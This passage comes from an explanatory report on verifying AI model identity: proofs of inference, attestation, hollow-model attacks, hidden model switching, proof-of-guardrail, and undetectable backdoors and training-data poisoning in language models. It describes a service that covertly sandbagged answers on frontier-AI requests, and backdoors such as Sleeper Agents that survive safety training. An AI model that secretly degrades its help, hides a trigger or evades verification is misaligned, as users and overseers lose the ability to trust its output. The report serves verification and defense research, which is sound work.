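- *Zero-knowledge:* the proof reveals nothing except that the claim is true. More precisely, someone who knows only the claim, and not the weights, could produce a fake transcript that looks just like a real one, as long as they may choose the random challenges themselves. A real proof therefore can't contain any usable information about the weights.

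FlashProve is a *zkSNARK*, a zero-knowledge proof that is short and requires no back-and-forth between prover and verifier. To make such a proof zero-knowledge, the prover mixes random numbers into its polynomials. Dalal's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes VEIL, a tool that makes hash-based proofs zero-knowledge with about 3% more work.

### What earlier systems cost

The 2024 system zkLLM took about 803 seconds to prove one forward pass (a single run over a text) of a model with 13 billion weights. *Verifiable AI Inference*, a survey by dcolley (2026), gives the time as roughly 15 minutes. *zkGPT*, by Qu, Sun and colleagues, reports about 25 seconds for GPT-2, a much smaller model that OpenAI released in 2019.

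Many groups have since built provers for language models. ZK-DeepSeek adapts a DeepSeek model for such proofs, and DeepProve, from the company Lagrange, builds on sumcheck and GKR. According to dcolley, checking a NanoZK proof takes 24 milliseconds per layer. That figure isn't comparable to zkLLM's 803 seconds, which is the time to make a proof.

The company Attestable published results for Google's Gemma 4 31B in August 2026. noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* notes that Attestable's prover handles up to 16,000 tokens, a sixteenth of the model's own limit. Attestable claims 100-bit security but hasn't named its proof system or published the parameters, so outsiders can't check the claim. noze also discusses an academic paper on zkPyTorch, a system that took 150 seconds per token for a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights. The test used a single processor core, and the paper doesn't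 describe the rest of the setup.

FlashProve's developers tested it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights. (A separate proof protocol is also called Maverick.) An earlier system, VerInf, had already proved inference on the same model. According to 智东西's *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包* (2026), a Chinese press account of FlashProve's technical report, VerInf's proof took 14.3 hours to make and filled 93.6 gigabytes. Checking it took even longer, 17.7 hours.

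| System | Model | Time to make the proof | What the time covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion weights | 803 seconds | One forward pass |
| zkGPT | GPT-2 | 25 seconds | One forward pass |
| zkPyTorch | Llama 3, 8 billion weights | 150 seconds | One token, on one processor core |
| VerInf | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights | 14.3 hours | 1,000 tokens, on a small desktop machine |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights | 9.3 seconds | 1,024 tokens, on a data-center chip, as one of 24 requests |

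These times can't be used to rank the systems, because the models, machines and amounts of text all differ. 杨 reports that FlashProve is 5,500 times as fast as earlier work, which is the ratio of VerInf's 14.3 hours to FlashProve's 9.3 seconds. Some of that gain comes from the hardware, since VerInf ran on a DGX Spark, a desktop computer, and FlashProve ran on an H100. The hardware accounts for much less of the improvement in proof size and checking time.

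### How FlashProve handles such a large model

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve as joint work with researchers at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare, among others. The host first encodes the weights and publishes a commitment to them. This setup takes about 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests, so a host that proved a million requests a day would have to repeat it about every 16 days. Each customer downloads about 6.5 megabytes once, then one proof per request.

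Llama 4 Maverick is a mixture of experts. Each expert layer sends a token to one of 128 experts and to one expert that all tokens share, so only about 17 billion of the model's 400 billion weights are active for any token. The work FlashProve's prover does is proportional to the number of active weights. It also proves that the model picked the right expert for each token without revealing which one, though the model's architecture isn't secret.

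The weights take up 232 gigabytes, but the chip holds only 80, so the prover keeps them in the machine's ordinary memory and moves them through the chip in pieces. It can also process several requests at once, which lets them share some of the work of checking the committed weights. According to 智东西, a proof takes about 58 seconds on its own, while a batch of 24 takes about 223 seconds. In *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, Razzaq (2026) reports a slightly higher speed for batches of 64, but according to FlashProve's documentation, batches of this size are unreliable on an 80-gigabyte chip.

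### What one proof covers

Anthropic's figure of 110 tokens per second counts all the tokens in each request, including the prompt. In the main test, each request had a window of 1,024 tokens, and the proof checked only the output token right after the prompt. As 智东西 explains, the proof showed that this token had the highest score in a whole-number version of the model, which the researchers made from public 4-bit weights.

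A customer normally wants to check the whole reply. The researchers tested this too and found no measurable difference in proving time. That makes sense, because the model calculates scores at every position in the window anyway, and the prover's only extra step is to show that each token of the reply had the top score. The proving speed was 39.1 tokens per second, counting only reply tokens.

A host can pass *TOPLOC* and Liu's protocol with an answer from a substitute model, but FlashProve's proof would fail unless the promised model would have chosen the same tokens.

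But FlashProve can't currently verify an answer containing a token that didn't have the highest score. Most services usually draw tokens at random, so an honest host often returns such tokens.

Commercial hosts also run models in floating-point arithmetic, and the whole-number version can give different answers. In one of Anthropic's examples, the floating-point model's answer was to boil something for 7 minutes, while the whole-number model gave 8. A customer who saw this mismatch couldn't tell whether someone had tampered with the answer. A host could avoid the problem by serving the whole-number model and always picking the top token, but it would have to change how it runs its service.

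The 1,024-token limit is probably the most serious restriction for now. The prompt and reply together must fit in perhaps 750 words, while leading models can process hundreds of thousands of tokens or more. A long system prompt alone could fill the window.

### The price of a request

The cost of proving one request in a batch of 24 is

$$\frac{223\ \text{seconds}}{24} \approx 9.3\ \text{seconds}$$

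on one H100. If the chip rents for \$2.50 an hour, that is about two thirds of a cent. The proof is 18.78 megabytes, thousands of times the size of the text it covers. Checking it takes about 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, or 21 seconds on a single thread, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. An ordinary laptop could probably do it.

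For comparison, the researchers ran an 8-bit version of the model on eight H100s with vLLM. Proving a batch took about 72 times as much chip time as vLLM did, and about 94 times as much when vLLM was at its busiest. Press reports describe this as 70 to 95 times the cost of ordinary inference. But according to 智东西, the comparison covers only *prefill*, the stage in which a model reads a prompt all at once. Writing a reply takes more chip time per token, so the ratio should be lower for requests with long replies.

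Proving every request would still take a lot of hardware. A host with a million requests of this size per day would need about 108 H100s running continuously to make the proofs, and fewer than two for prefill. The proofs would total almost 19 terabytes a day. By comparison, a trusted execution environment slowed a busy server by about 3% in Cai and colleagues' test.

A host could instead prove a random sample of requests. Proving one in a thousand would take a single H100 about two and a half hours a day. This would be as reliable as recomputing the same share of requests at exposing a host that diverts some of them, and no auditor would need a copy of the weights. The host would have to send its answers before it learned which ones to prove, and customers would have to treat a refusal to prove an answer as a failed check.

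Proofs may come to require less computation. Shahabi cites an estimate by Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, that GKR can cut the overhead of proving a computation from about 100 times to less than 15. According to a talk summarized in *AViD Workshop 2026*, real-time proofs for the most advanced models are increasingly plausible in the coming years. FlashProve isn't close to real time, since the customer waits nearly four minutes for a batch to finish.

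### What the Lean proofs verify

A mistake in a proof system can let false claims through, and few people can find one. Claude helped build FlashProve. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, the developers found that Claude's choices could be hard to audit, so they had the main security guarantees proved in Lean. Lean is a language in which a computer checks every step of a mathematical argument. Dalal, who also worked on FlashProve, had earlier used Claude and Lean the same way to check thirty pages of arguments behind VEIL.

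According to 杨, the Lean files make up about 95% of FlashProve's published material, or nearly 400 megabytes. A computer has checked the reasoning, so people only have to read the statements at the top, of which 杨 counts six, and the definitions they use. People have to read these because a computer can confirm that a theorem follows, but not that it describes what the designers meant.

FlashProve exists in three forms: a paper, a formal protocol in Lean, and the code that runs. Pogorelec reports that Anthropic doesn't promise that all three match. Each gap has different consequences:

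- *From the paper to Lean.* Somebody has to compare the two by hand. Anthropic supplies an interactive tool to help.
- *From Lean to the verifier.* There are two verifiers. One is written in Lean, and its developers have proved that it accepts only statements that the soundness theorem covers, but it is slow. The fast one is written in C++ and has no such proof. The two agreed on every test proof, which is good evidence but can't rule out a rare error. A customer with a lot at stake could run the slow one.
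- *From Lean to the prover.* The prover has no formal proof either. This matters less to customers, because a correct verifier rejects a false claim no matter how faulty the prover is. It matters more to a developer with secret weights, since a faulty prover might leak information about them.

智东西 adds that the formal proof of zero-knowledge covers only requests that the prover handles one at a time, while the figure of 9.3 seconds per request depends on handling 24 together. A developer who wanted the formal guarantee for its secret weights would have to accept 58 seconds per request, about six times as long. With an open-weight model like Llama 4 Maverick, leaking the weights is not a concern because they are already public.

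### Where such proofs could be useful

FlashProve returns the answer first and generates the proof afterwards, on separate hardware. A customer may therefore act on a reply before learning that an intruder altered it, and if a reply leaks a secret, a later proof can't undo the leak. This makes the proofs better suited to audits than to protecting a live conversation.

Like the hashes in attestation reports, proofs against the same commitment could show that customers get the model that outside evaluators tested. Proofs could also expose a less obvious substitution that Сизов (2026) mentions in *Anthropic працює над системою для підтвердження ідентичності моделей штучного інтелекту*, in which a company secretly uses a more expensive model to improve its test results.

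Anthropic also suggests proving that a model made an honest attempt at a task. Before releasing software, a developer could prove that a particular model had used at least a million tokens to look for security flaws in it and found none. At 110 tokens per second, the proof would take one H100 about two and a half hours, but few programs would fit into windows of 1,024 tokens. Regulators could use similar proofs to confirm that a company's chips had done the inference the company reported, although it might still be training another model on other chips.

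Anthropic describes FlashProve as "intermediate progress, and not a completed research agenda". According to Сизов, neither Anthropic nor any other lab plans to deploy it.

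## Does verifying the weights verify the assistant?

A proof of inference ties an answer to a commitment, and an attestation report can tie a server to a hash. The commitment and the hash are just strings of digits, so users have to trust somebody's claim that a particular string belongs to "Claude Fable 5" or "GPT-4o". Even if the claim is true, the weights are only one part of the assistant that people use. The developer also writes a system prompt, filters requests and decides which model receives them.

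### A valid proof for the wrong model

With an open-weight model, anyone can check the commitment against the released file. With a closed model, customers know only what the developer tells them, such as its size. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) examines what a proof adds in that case. The developer publishes the model's architecture, commits to secret weights and proves that an answer follows from them. The proof shows that some set of weights matches the commitment and produces this answer in this architecture, but not that they are the weights of the model the developer described.

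Gong and colleagues gave a large model weights that made it produce exactly the same answers as a much smaller one. A provider could then run the small model for its customers and still produce valid proofs for the large one. In their test, the small model had 6 layers, and the declared model had 12 layers that were twice as wide. A genuine model of the declared size took 2.4 times as long as the small model to process a prompt and 3.1 times as long to generate the reply. The "hollow" model took no longer than the small one, and its proofs were the same size as the genuine model's.

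The cryptography worked as intended, because the answers did come from the committed weights. Customers would be misled only if they took the proof as evidence of the model's size or of the work done on their request. Gong and colleagues found that two cryptocurrency companies, Ledger and CoinGecko, explain such proofs in ways that encourage this mistake.

The provider saves money by using the hollow model only if it has to prove few of its answers, because proofs for that model took about as long to make as proofs for a genuine large one, and far longer than the inference itself. A provider could well have to prove only a few, since checking a small random sample is the cheapest way to use proofs.

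The reviewers who accepted the paper doubted that providers have much reason to do this. Customers mostly judge a model by its answers, so they would notice if a provider greatly exaggerated its size, and a small exaggeration would save the provider little. That seems right for customers who test a model before they pay for it. But a developer could exploit the gap without exaggerating the model's size. It could commit to last year's weights, or to a cheaper variant of the same size, and sell them under a new name from the first day, and every proof would still pass.

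More cryptography doesn't easily solve this problem. A developer could prove that its weights aren't mostly zeros, but Gong and colleagues expect that better-disguised weights would also pass that test. Trusted hardware could ensure that the server carries out the whole declared computation, which would remove the saving, but customers would still get the small model's answers.

### Who could vouch for a commitment?

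An outside evaluator could publish test scores together with the commitment. To make sure that the scores belong to the committed model, the evaluator would ask for a proof or an attestation report with each test answer and check that each one refers to that commitment. A hollow model would get the small model's scores, however many layers the developer declared.

A developer may want to keep its model private, and the auditor may not want to reveal the test questions, because a developer that knew them could train a model to pass. At the workshop described in *AViD Workshop 2026*, Koen van der Veen of OpenMined presented ways to run an audit that keep both the model and the questions secret. An earlier proposal, attestable audits, uses trusted hardware to show users that the model they are talking to has passed a given audit.

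Evaluators would also have to record which weights they tested, because these often aren't the ones that customers get. For Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic ran its expert tests for biological and chemical risks on an earlier version without the usual training to refuse harmful requests. It expected this version and the final model to perform similarly but didn't compare them directly. There are good reasons to test a version that doesn't refuse, but its commitment would differ from the released model's. An evaluator who honestly vouched for the tested version could still know little about the released one.

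In April 2025, Meta published the weights of Llama 4 Maverick and advertised a second-place score of 1417 on LMArena, a website where people vote on which of two anonymous answers is better. The score belonged to an "experimental chat version" that Meta hadn't released. Meta's announcement used that phrase, but many readers thought the score was for the model they could download. LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was customized to appeal to voters. When LMArena later added the published version, it ranked around 32nd.

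If LMArena had listed a commitment or hash for each entry, anyone could have checked it against the downloadable file and seen that the two didn't match. Meta could still have entered the experimental version, but it couldn't have passed the score off as the published model's.

A company can also move a model's name from one set of weights to another. OpenAI, for example, has sold GPT-4o under a short name that it pointed to successive dated versions. Kind (2025), in *What Does Verifiable Inference Get You?*, complains that OpenAI regularly swaps models without telling users. OpenAI has also offered dated names for customers who wanted a fixed version, but it controls which weights those names refer to as well.

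A public log could help with this if developers added an entry with the name, date and commitment whenever they released a model or pointed an existing name at a different one. Like the logs of approved server software, it would show every user the same commitment, so giving one customer a special version or changing the model behind a name without notice would leave a trace. The log wouldn't show that the first entry was accurate, but an evaluator's signature on the entry would give users some evidence of that.

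Some names stand for several models. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, a *router* behind that name chose a model for each request. Users complained about inconsistent answers, and Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI fixed faulty routing. Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois who has studied routing, told Fortune he believed the router sometimes sent parts of the same query to different models, though he couldn't confirm it. A log entry for a name like GPT-5 would have to list every model behind it. If a user's software accepted any model on that list, the user could still be given the cheapest one every time, so each reply would also have to identify the model that produced it.

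### Same weights, different assistant

Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have identical weights but different scores. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of programming work done by typing commands, Anthropic reports 88% for Mythos 5 and 84.3% for Fable 5. In 20.9% of Fable's attempts, one of its filters triggered and the older Opus 4.8 finished the task.

The system prompt can matter as much as the filters. Anthropic found that the new model handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models, and largely fixed this by changing the system prompt on its website, claude.ai. A company that builds a product on the same weights supplies its own prompt, so its users don't automatically get that fix.

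A developer can also change how a running model behaves without changing the original weight file. It can add an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights like those LoRA trains. Or it can use a *steering vector*, a list of numbers that the server adds to the model's activations to push its behavior in a chosen direction.

### Claude Fable 5's hidden safeguard

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with visible filters that passed flagged requests to Opus 4.8. Its system card also described a safeguard for requests about developing frontier language models, such as building the systems used to train them or designing AI chips. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes the card as saying that this safeguard would "not be visible to the user". Fable would still answer, but Anthropic would make it less effective by altering the prompt, steering the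 model or adding an adapter. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organizations.

Anthropic restricted these requests because it thought Fable might speed up other developers who were building equally risky models with weaker safeguards. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models, but it argued that the terms wouldn't stop the people most willing to break them.

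The protests began within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes critics who include people who usually side with Anthropic on safety. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote that the "secret sabotage" policy strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behavior. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's project to build an AI scientist, pointed out that researchers who use AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's might get worse help with the AI part of their work.

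Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, accepted that Anthropic was entitled to restrict its product. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, he objected to the secrecy. He called a model that gets less intelligent without telling him "categorically misaligned AI" and asked why Anthropic hadn't used a visible filter, as it did for biology. Because it hadn't, he suspected the safeguard had more to do with protecting Anthropic's lead than with safety.

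When Anthropic reversed the policy, it explained why it had hidden the safeguard, in a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026). It said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so a visible one has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden one, it said, can cover a narrower range of requests, which allowed Anthropic to release the model quickly with very few false alarms. The company called this "the wrong tradeoff" and apologized.

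Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thinks this reasoning was sincere but the decision was a serious mistake. People who want to evade the filter can learn from its notices which wordings get through, so the developer has to block many more harmless requests to compensate. But if the filter is hidden, every user who gets a strange answer about machine learning may suspect sabotage. He would prefer an open filter that triggers ten times as often to a hidden one that makes a tenth or half of all organizations nervous.

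That argument seems right, and verification makes it stronger. The 0.03% figure was Anthropic's own estimate, and nobody outside the company could check it. Mowshowitz saw many people online confidently claim that the true rate must be higher, and Anthropic had no way to prove them wrong.

Anthropic announced the change within two days and revised the system card on 11 June. Flagged requests would now go to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as with the other filters. Programs that call the model directly get a refusal and a reason by default. Their developers can instead choose an automatic switch to another model, and the reply then includes a record of the switch.

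Goldman reports that Anthropic warned users they might see more false alarms while it refined the filters. Users also can't tell from the visible version which models are behind the name. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes a later arrangement in which some biology requests to Fable 5 are routed to Opus 5, so the backup model had changed while the name "Fable 5" stayed the same. In September, Anthropic again released one model in two forms, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

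### Emotional messages to GPT-4o

OpenAI had faced a similar dispute in September 2025, when some users who had chosen GPT-4o in ChatGPT noticed that other models were answering some of their messages. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained in a post quoted by Willison (2025) that OpenAI was testing a safety system. When a conversation turned to sensitive or emotional topics, ChatGPT might switch to GPT-5 or a reasoning model designed to handle them with more care. It chose the model separately for each message. The Decoder points out that an earlier OpenAI blog post had presented such switching as a measure for "acute distress", a much narrower category.

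According to TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*, users couldn't turn the system off, and it wasn't clear when a switch had happened. One user called the model selection menu "basically UI theater". Turley said ChatGPT would name the active model if asked, but users have to trust that answer just as they trust the name on the menu.

OpenAI switched some people who had chosen GPT-4o to another model without telling them, though it may well have been right that a different model would treat a distressed person better. Anthropic's hidden safeguard in Fable left the named model in place but made it less capable. A check of the model's identity could in principle expose OpenAI's switch, but it could easily miss Anthropic's safeguard.

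### What would each method have found?

The public learned about Fable's hidden safeguard because Anthropic disclosed it. No outside test found it, and the usual tests of a model's answers probably never would have. Their prompts call for random numbers, colors or continuations of Wikipedia articles, none of which would have triggered a filter for AI development. Asking more questions helps detect a host that diverts a random tenth of its requests, but it doesn't help detect a filter like this one unless some of the questions are on the affected topic.

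A tester who guessed the topic would still have needed answers from an unrestricted copy to compare with. Mythos 5 was the obvious candidate, but only vetted partners could use it. Comparing Fable's answers with those from a week earlier wouldn't have worked, because the safeguard was there from the first day. The safeguard might have left few other signs, since Anthropic expected "minimal behavioral impact" apart from the reduced help with frontier models, according to the original card as quoted by Mowshowitz. Anthropic says that early prototypes, by contrast, caused repeated reasoning failures.

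Because Fable's weights are secret, only an auditor with a copy could have rerun its answers. If the service handled a million requests a day, the safeguard would have affected about 300 of them. An auditor who reran a random one in a thousand would have had a 26% chance of picking at least one affected request in a day, and an 88% chance in a week. A single mismatch among a week's 7,000 checks is easy to dismiss as noise unless the service's answers are exactly repeatable. The auditor's log would also have to contain the message as the user sent it, because a rerun of the altered prompt would match the service's answer.

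The other methods depend on which intervention the developer used:

| Intervention | Hash of the weight file | Attestation of the whole service | Proof of inference for the affected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered prompt | Reveals nothing | Reveals it to someone who reads the code | Reveals it if the user can see the complete input |
| Steering vector | Reveals nothing | Reveals it to someone who reads the code | Fails, because the answer doesn't follow from the committed weights |
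| Adapter | Reveals nothing unless it also covers the adapter | Reveals it to someone who reads the code | Fails, unless the commitment includes the adapter |
| Switch to another model | Reveals nothing if the promised file is also loaded | Reveals it to someone who reads the code | Fails against the promised model's commitment |

An attestation report containing only the hash of Fable's weights would have been accurate but useless here. A report on the whole service would have covered the filter, the steering vectors and the code that alters prompts, as long as they all ran inside the protected environment. But someone would still have had to read the source code to find the safeguard. That person would probably have been an auditor under a confidentiality agreement, because Anthropic had a reason to keep the details of its filters private.

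A proof of inference would be the best evidence against steering and adapters, because both change the calculation itself. It is weaker against altered prompts, because it shows only that an answer follows from some input. Users still have to check that this input consists of their own message and a system prompt they know. A developer that keeps its system prompt secret could hide an extra instruction there.

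Users would also need a proof for the particular answer they doubted. Even then, the developer could commit to a second, weakened model and list both under the name "Fable 5". Every answer would have a valid proof, and only users who required proofs to match the first commitment would notice.

### Promises about the whole system

Forethought sees the Fable case as evidence that rules for training a model aren't enough. Anthropic's constitution, which describes how the company wants Claude to behave, tells Claude to help as well as it can or make clear where it is falling short. It rules out "deceptively sandbagging", or secretly doing worse than it could. Anthropic trained the model toward that standard and then built a service around it that violated the standard.

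Forethought proposes that companies pledge not to use undisclosed interventions that alter answers only under certain conditions. Employees who saw their company break the pledge would have good grounds to speak out. This could work because it usually takes several people to build and maintain such an intervention. But a pledge against "undisclosed" interventions might not have ruled out Fable's safeguard, which Anthropic disclosed in one passage of a 319-page document. Forethought therefore wants the pledge to include a standard for how prominent a disclosure must be.

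Its other proposal is a *system spec*, which would cover the whole service, including prompts, filters and routing. Several companies already publish a model spec, which describes how they want their models to behave. A company could instead declare that its existing model spec applies to every product built on the model. Under such a rule, Anthropic couldn't have defended the hidden safeguard by saying that Claude itself was honest.

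A system spec would be hard to write. Mowshowitz argues that every AI company already suppresses some answers in ways users can't see, mostly through training. A spec that promised no hidden influence would be false from the start, so it would have to say which kinds of influence it covers. Like a pledge, a spec is also only a statement of intent. Forethought calls the protection such promises offer "rather weak" and wants outside verification to follow.

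Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its Claude apps, and xAI began publishing those of its chatbot Grok in May 2025, after someone changed Grok's prompt without authorization. Publication lets outsiders criticize the instructions, but it doesn't show that the server uses the published text. If an employee changed the live prompt, the public copy could stay the same. The developer could fix this by including the prompt's hash in an attestation report, or by making the prompt part of the input in a proof. Neither would cover a safeguard like Fable's unless the developer also published the text it adds to flagged requests.

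### Proving that a filter ran

Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, developed a way to prove that one part of a service is in use without revealing the rest. They studied *agents*, AI programs that can take actions such as searching the web. An agent's developer may claim that it uses a safety filter, or *guardrail*, but users can't tell whether it does.

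In their system, the developer loads an open-source program that contains the guardrail into a trusted execution environment, and the hardware measures it. The developer then loads the private agent, which the measurement doesn't cover. All messages to and from the agent pass through the measured program. For an input $x$ and a response $r$, the hardware signs the measurement together with

$$d = \text{Hash}(x, r).$$

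A user makes the usual attestation checks, and also hashes the conversation and compares the result with $d$. If the developer has removed the guardrail or edited the response afterwards, one of these checks fails. Jin and colleagues changed the guardrail's code in 10 trials and the response in 100, and the checks caught every change.

Running the agent and guardrail this way took 34% longer on average. Signing each response added about a tenth of a second, and checking the signature took 5 milliseconds. The server cost 18.5 times as much, mainly because it needed more memory, but still only 19 cents an hour.

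The system proves that a guardrail ran, but the guardrail may not work well. Jin and colleagues used Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, and it caught only 54% of the unsafe examples in their test. A dishonest developer can also study the public guardrail and design an agent whose harmful answers get past it. The researchers therefore warn against advertising a proof of guardrail as a proof of safety. They suggest that users ask for guardrails that the research community has tested and recommends.

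The original problem also comes back easily, as their prototype shows. The measured program called Llama Guard 3 through OpenRouter, the reseller, instead of running it. The agent's own model, GPT-5.1, also ran on someone else's servers. The signed report could prove that the program had sent the text to OpenRouter, but not which model had judged it. Jin and colleagues leave users to decide whether to trust such outside services. A developer could avoid the problem by running the filter's model inside the protected environment, but that would need more powerful hardware.

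Fable's users wanted to know that no hidden filter was weakening their answers, and a proof that one filter ran doesn't rule out another. In Jin and colleagues' design, the private agent could contain a safeguard like Fable's, and every check would still pass. To show that nothing else had affected an answer, the developer would have to let users, or at least an auditor they trust, inspect the entire path from the user's message to the reply.

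## Can a user rule out a hidden backdoor in published weights?

A user can download a model's public weights, check that the file's hash matches the developer's, and run the model at home, where nobody else can filter or steer its answers. But the matching hash shows only that the user has the same file as everyone else, and that file could still contain a backdoor that a secret trigger would activate.

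A developer might plant a backdoor on purpose, or an outsider might plant one by slipping text into the training data. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes backdoors in the weights from malicious code in a model's files, which ordinary malware scanners can look for. The model learns a backdoor in training, like everything else it can do.

### Why reading and testing aren't enough

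A secret password shows up in a program's source code because some line has to compare the user's input with it. A model, by contrast, may use billions of weights for every token, and no single weight encodes a rule like "if this phrase appears, do that".

Asking the model questions doesn't rule out a backdoor either. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $100{,}000^5 = 10^{25}$ possible five-token triggers, and an auditor who tried a billion per second would need about 300 million years to test them all. Many real backdoors are easier to activate because part of the trigger is often enough, but an auditor still has to know roughly which triggers to try.

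### A proof that some backdoors are undetectable

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) showed that for some models, no practical test can detect a backdoor. In the paper's example, a bank hires a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The classifier does well on all the bank's tests, but the company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing a few details.

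Let $h$ be a classifier from honest training and $\tilde h$ one with a backdoor. The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test $D$ satisfies

$$\big|\Pr[D(h)=1]-\Pr[D(\tilde h)=1]\big| \le \varepsilon,$$

where $D = 1$ means that the test raises an alarm and $\varepsilon$ is negligibly small. "Efficient" means that the test's running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the size of the model. A test that flagged 90% of the altered classifiers would therefore also flag about 90% of the honest ones.

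The strength of the result depends on what the tester can see:

- *Testers who can only send queries.* For them, the proof covers any classifier. It assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most of cryptography depends on the same assumption. The backdoor responds only to inputs that carry a valid digital signature, so nobody without the key can find even one input on which the two classifiers differ. Someone who inspected the weights might notice the signature check, but still couldn't set it off.
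- *Testers who see all the weights.* Here the proof covers only two kinds of small network, each with one hidden layer of randomly drawn weights. For one kind, it assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard, as much modern encryption does. For the other, it assumes that nobody can efficiently find a certain faint pattern in random data.

In the second case, the trainer uses the agreed method and data but tampers with the random numbers. An auditor who repeated the training with the trainer's random numbers would get identical weights and miss the tampering. The auditor would have to supply the random numbers or check where they came from.

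### Does the proof reach language models?

The proof that a backdoor can be undetectable to testers who see the weights doesn't cover ordinary language models. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) explains that the proof requires weights drawn from a known random distribution, but nobody can write down the distribution of a trained model's weights.

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) covers language models, but only *obfuscated* ones, which contain parts scrambled by a cryptographic method so that nobody can work out what those parts do. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, describe this method as far from practical. They also point out that even the honest models in that proof must contain scrambled parts. The models people download don't contain such parts.

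Bogdanov and colleagues' result covers networks with many layers and holds even against testers with unlimited computing power. If the first layer turns $n$ input numbers into $m$, no test can distinguish altered models from unaltered ones with an advantage greater than roughly $\sqrt{m/n}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. The result requires that the first layer be random and stay fixed during training, and that the later layers not stretch or shrink differences between inputs too much. Language models normally fail the first condition because training changes all their layers.

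| Result | Models covered | Testers who can't detect the backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, first proof | Any classifier | Efficient ones who can only send queries |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, second proof | Networks with one hidden layer of random weights | Efficient ones who see the weights |
| *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors* | Obfuscated networks and language models | Efficient ones who see the weights |
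| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer | All, apart from a small error |

No theorem shows that an ordinary language model can hide a backdoor from someone who has its weights. But a general defense is unlikely. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) proves that efficient defense is impossible for any class of functions that includes obfuscated programs, and large neural networks can in principle represent such programs.

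### Two replies

In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) argues that attackers who can only poison the training data can't get this kind of protection. Their model has to learn which inputs are triggers from labeled examples, and a defender with equally many labeled examples can repeat the training and learn the same rule. If the attacker's model misses a share $\varepsilon_1$ of triggers and wrongly reacts to a share $\varepsilon_0$ of other inputs, the defender's version is wrong on at most $\max(\varepsilon_0, \varepsilon_1)$ of inputs. In experiments on four models with 7 to 9 billion weights, Kaneko found no backdoor that worked for the attacker but that the defender couldn't learn.

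This is useful after an incident, when investigators have examples of triggered inputs. A user who wonders whether a model has a backdoor has no such examples, and Kaneko says the result concerns reconstructing a trigger rule, not detecting that one exists. The result also doesn't cover backdoors that a developer writes directly into the weights.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, propose removing backdoors without finding them first, and compare this to washing one's hands without looking for germs. Their simplest example is a program $P$ that adds numbers modulo $n$ but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To add $x$ and $y$ safely, a user picks a random $u$ and computes

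$$P\big(P(x + u) + P(y - u)\big),$$

in which $u$ cancels out. Each of the three calls gets an input that the attacker couldn't have predicted, so all three are right about $0.85^3 = 61\%$ of the time. If the user repeats this 101 times with new random numbers and takes the most common answer, the result is wrong only about 1% of the time.

The trick works because the correct answers to different sums are related in a known way. The paper extends it to tasks whose correct answers nearly follow a linear function, a polynomial or a fairly simple logical rule. Nobody knows a comparable rule that connects the right answer to a request for a poem or a computer program with the right answers to a set of random requests. The paper describes its results as preliminary evidence for real-world models.

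### Planting backdoors in language models

Experimenters have planted backdoors in language models many times without advanced cryptography. The best-known early experiment is Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024). Its models behaved well until a trigger appeared, then either repeated a hostile sentence or wrote code with security holes. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the backdoors survived three standard safety training methods. One of these methods, in which developers search for prompts that cause bad behavior and train against it, made the backdoors harder to detect.

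In *Sleeper Agents*, the researchers controlled the training. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) examines how much an outsider would need to slip into the training data. The team trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. The backdoor, meant to make a model produce gibberish, failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-weight model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

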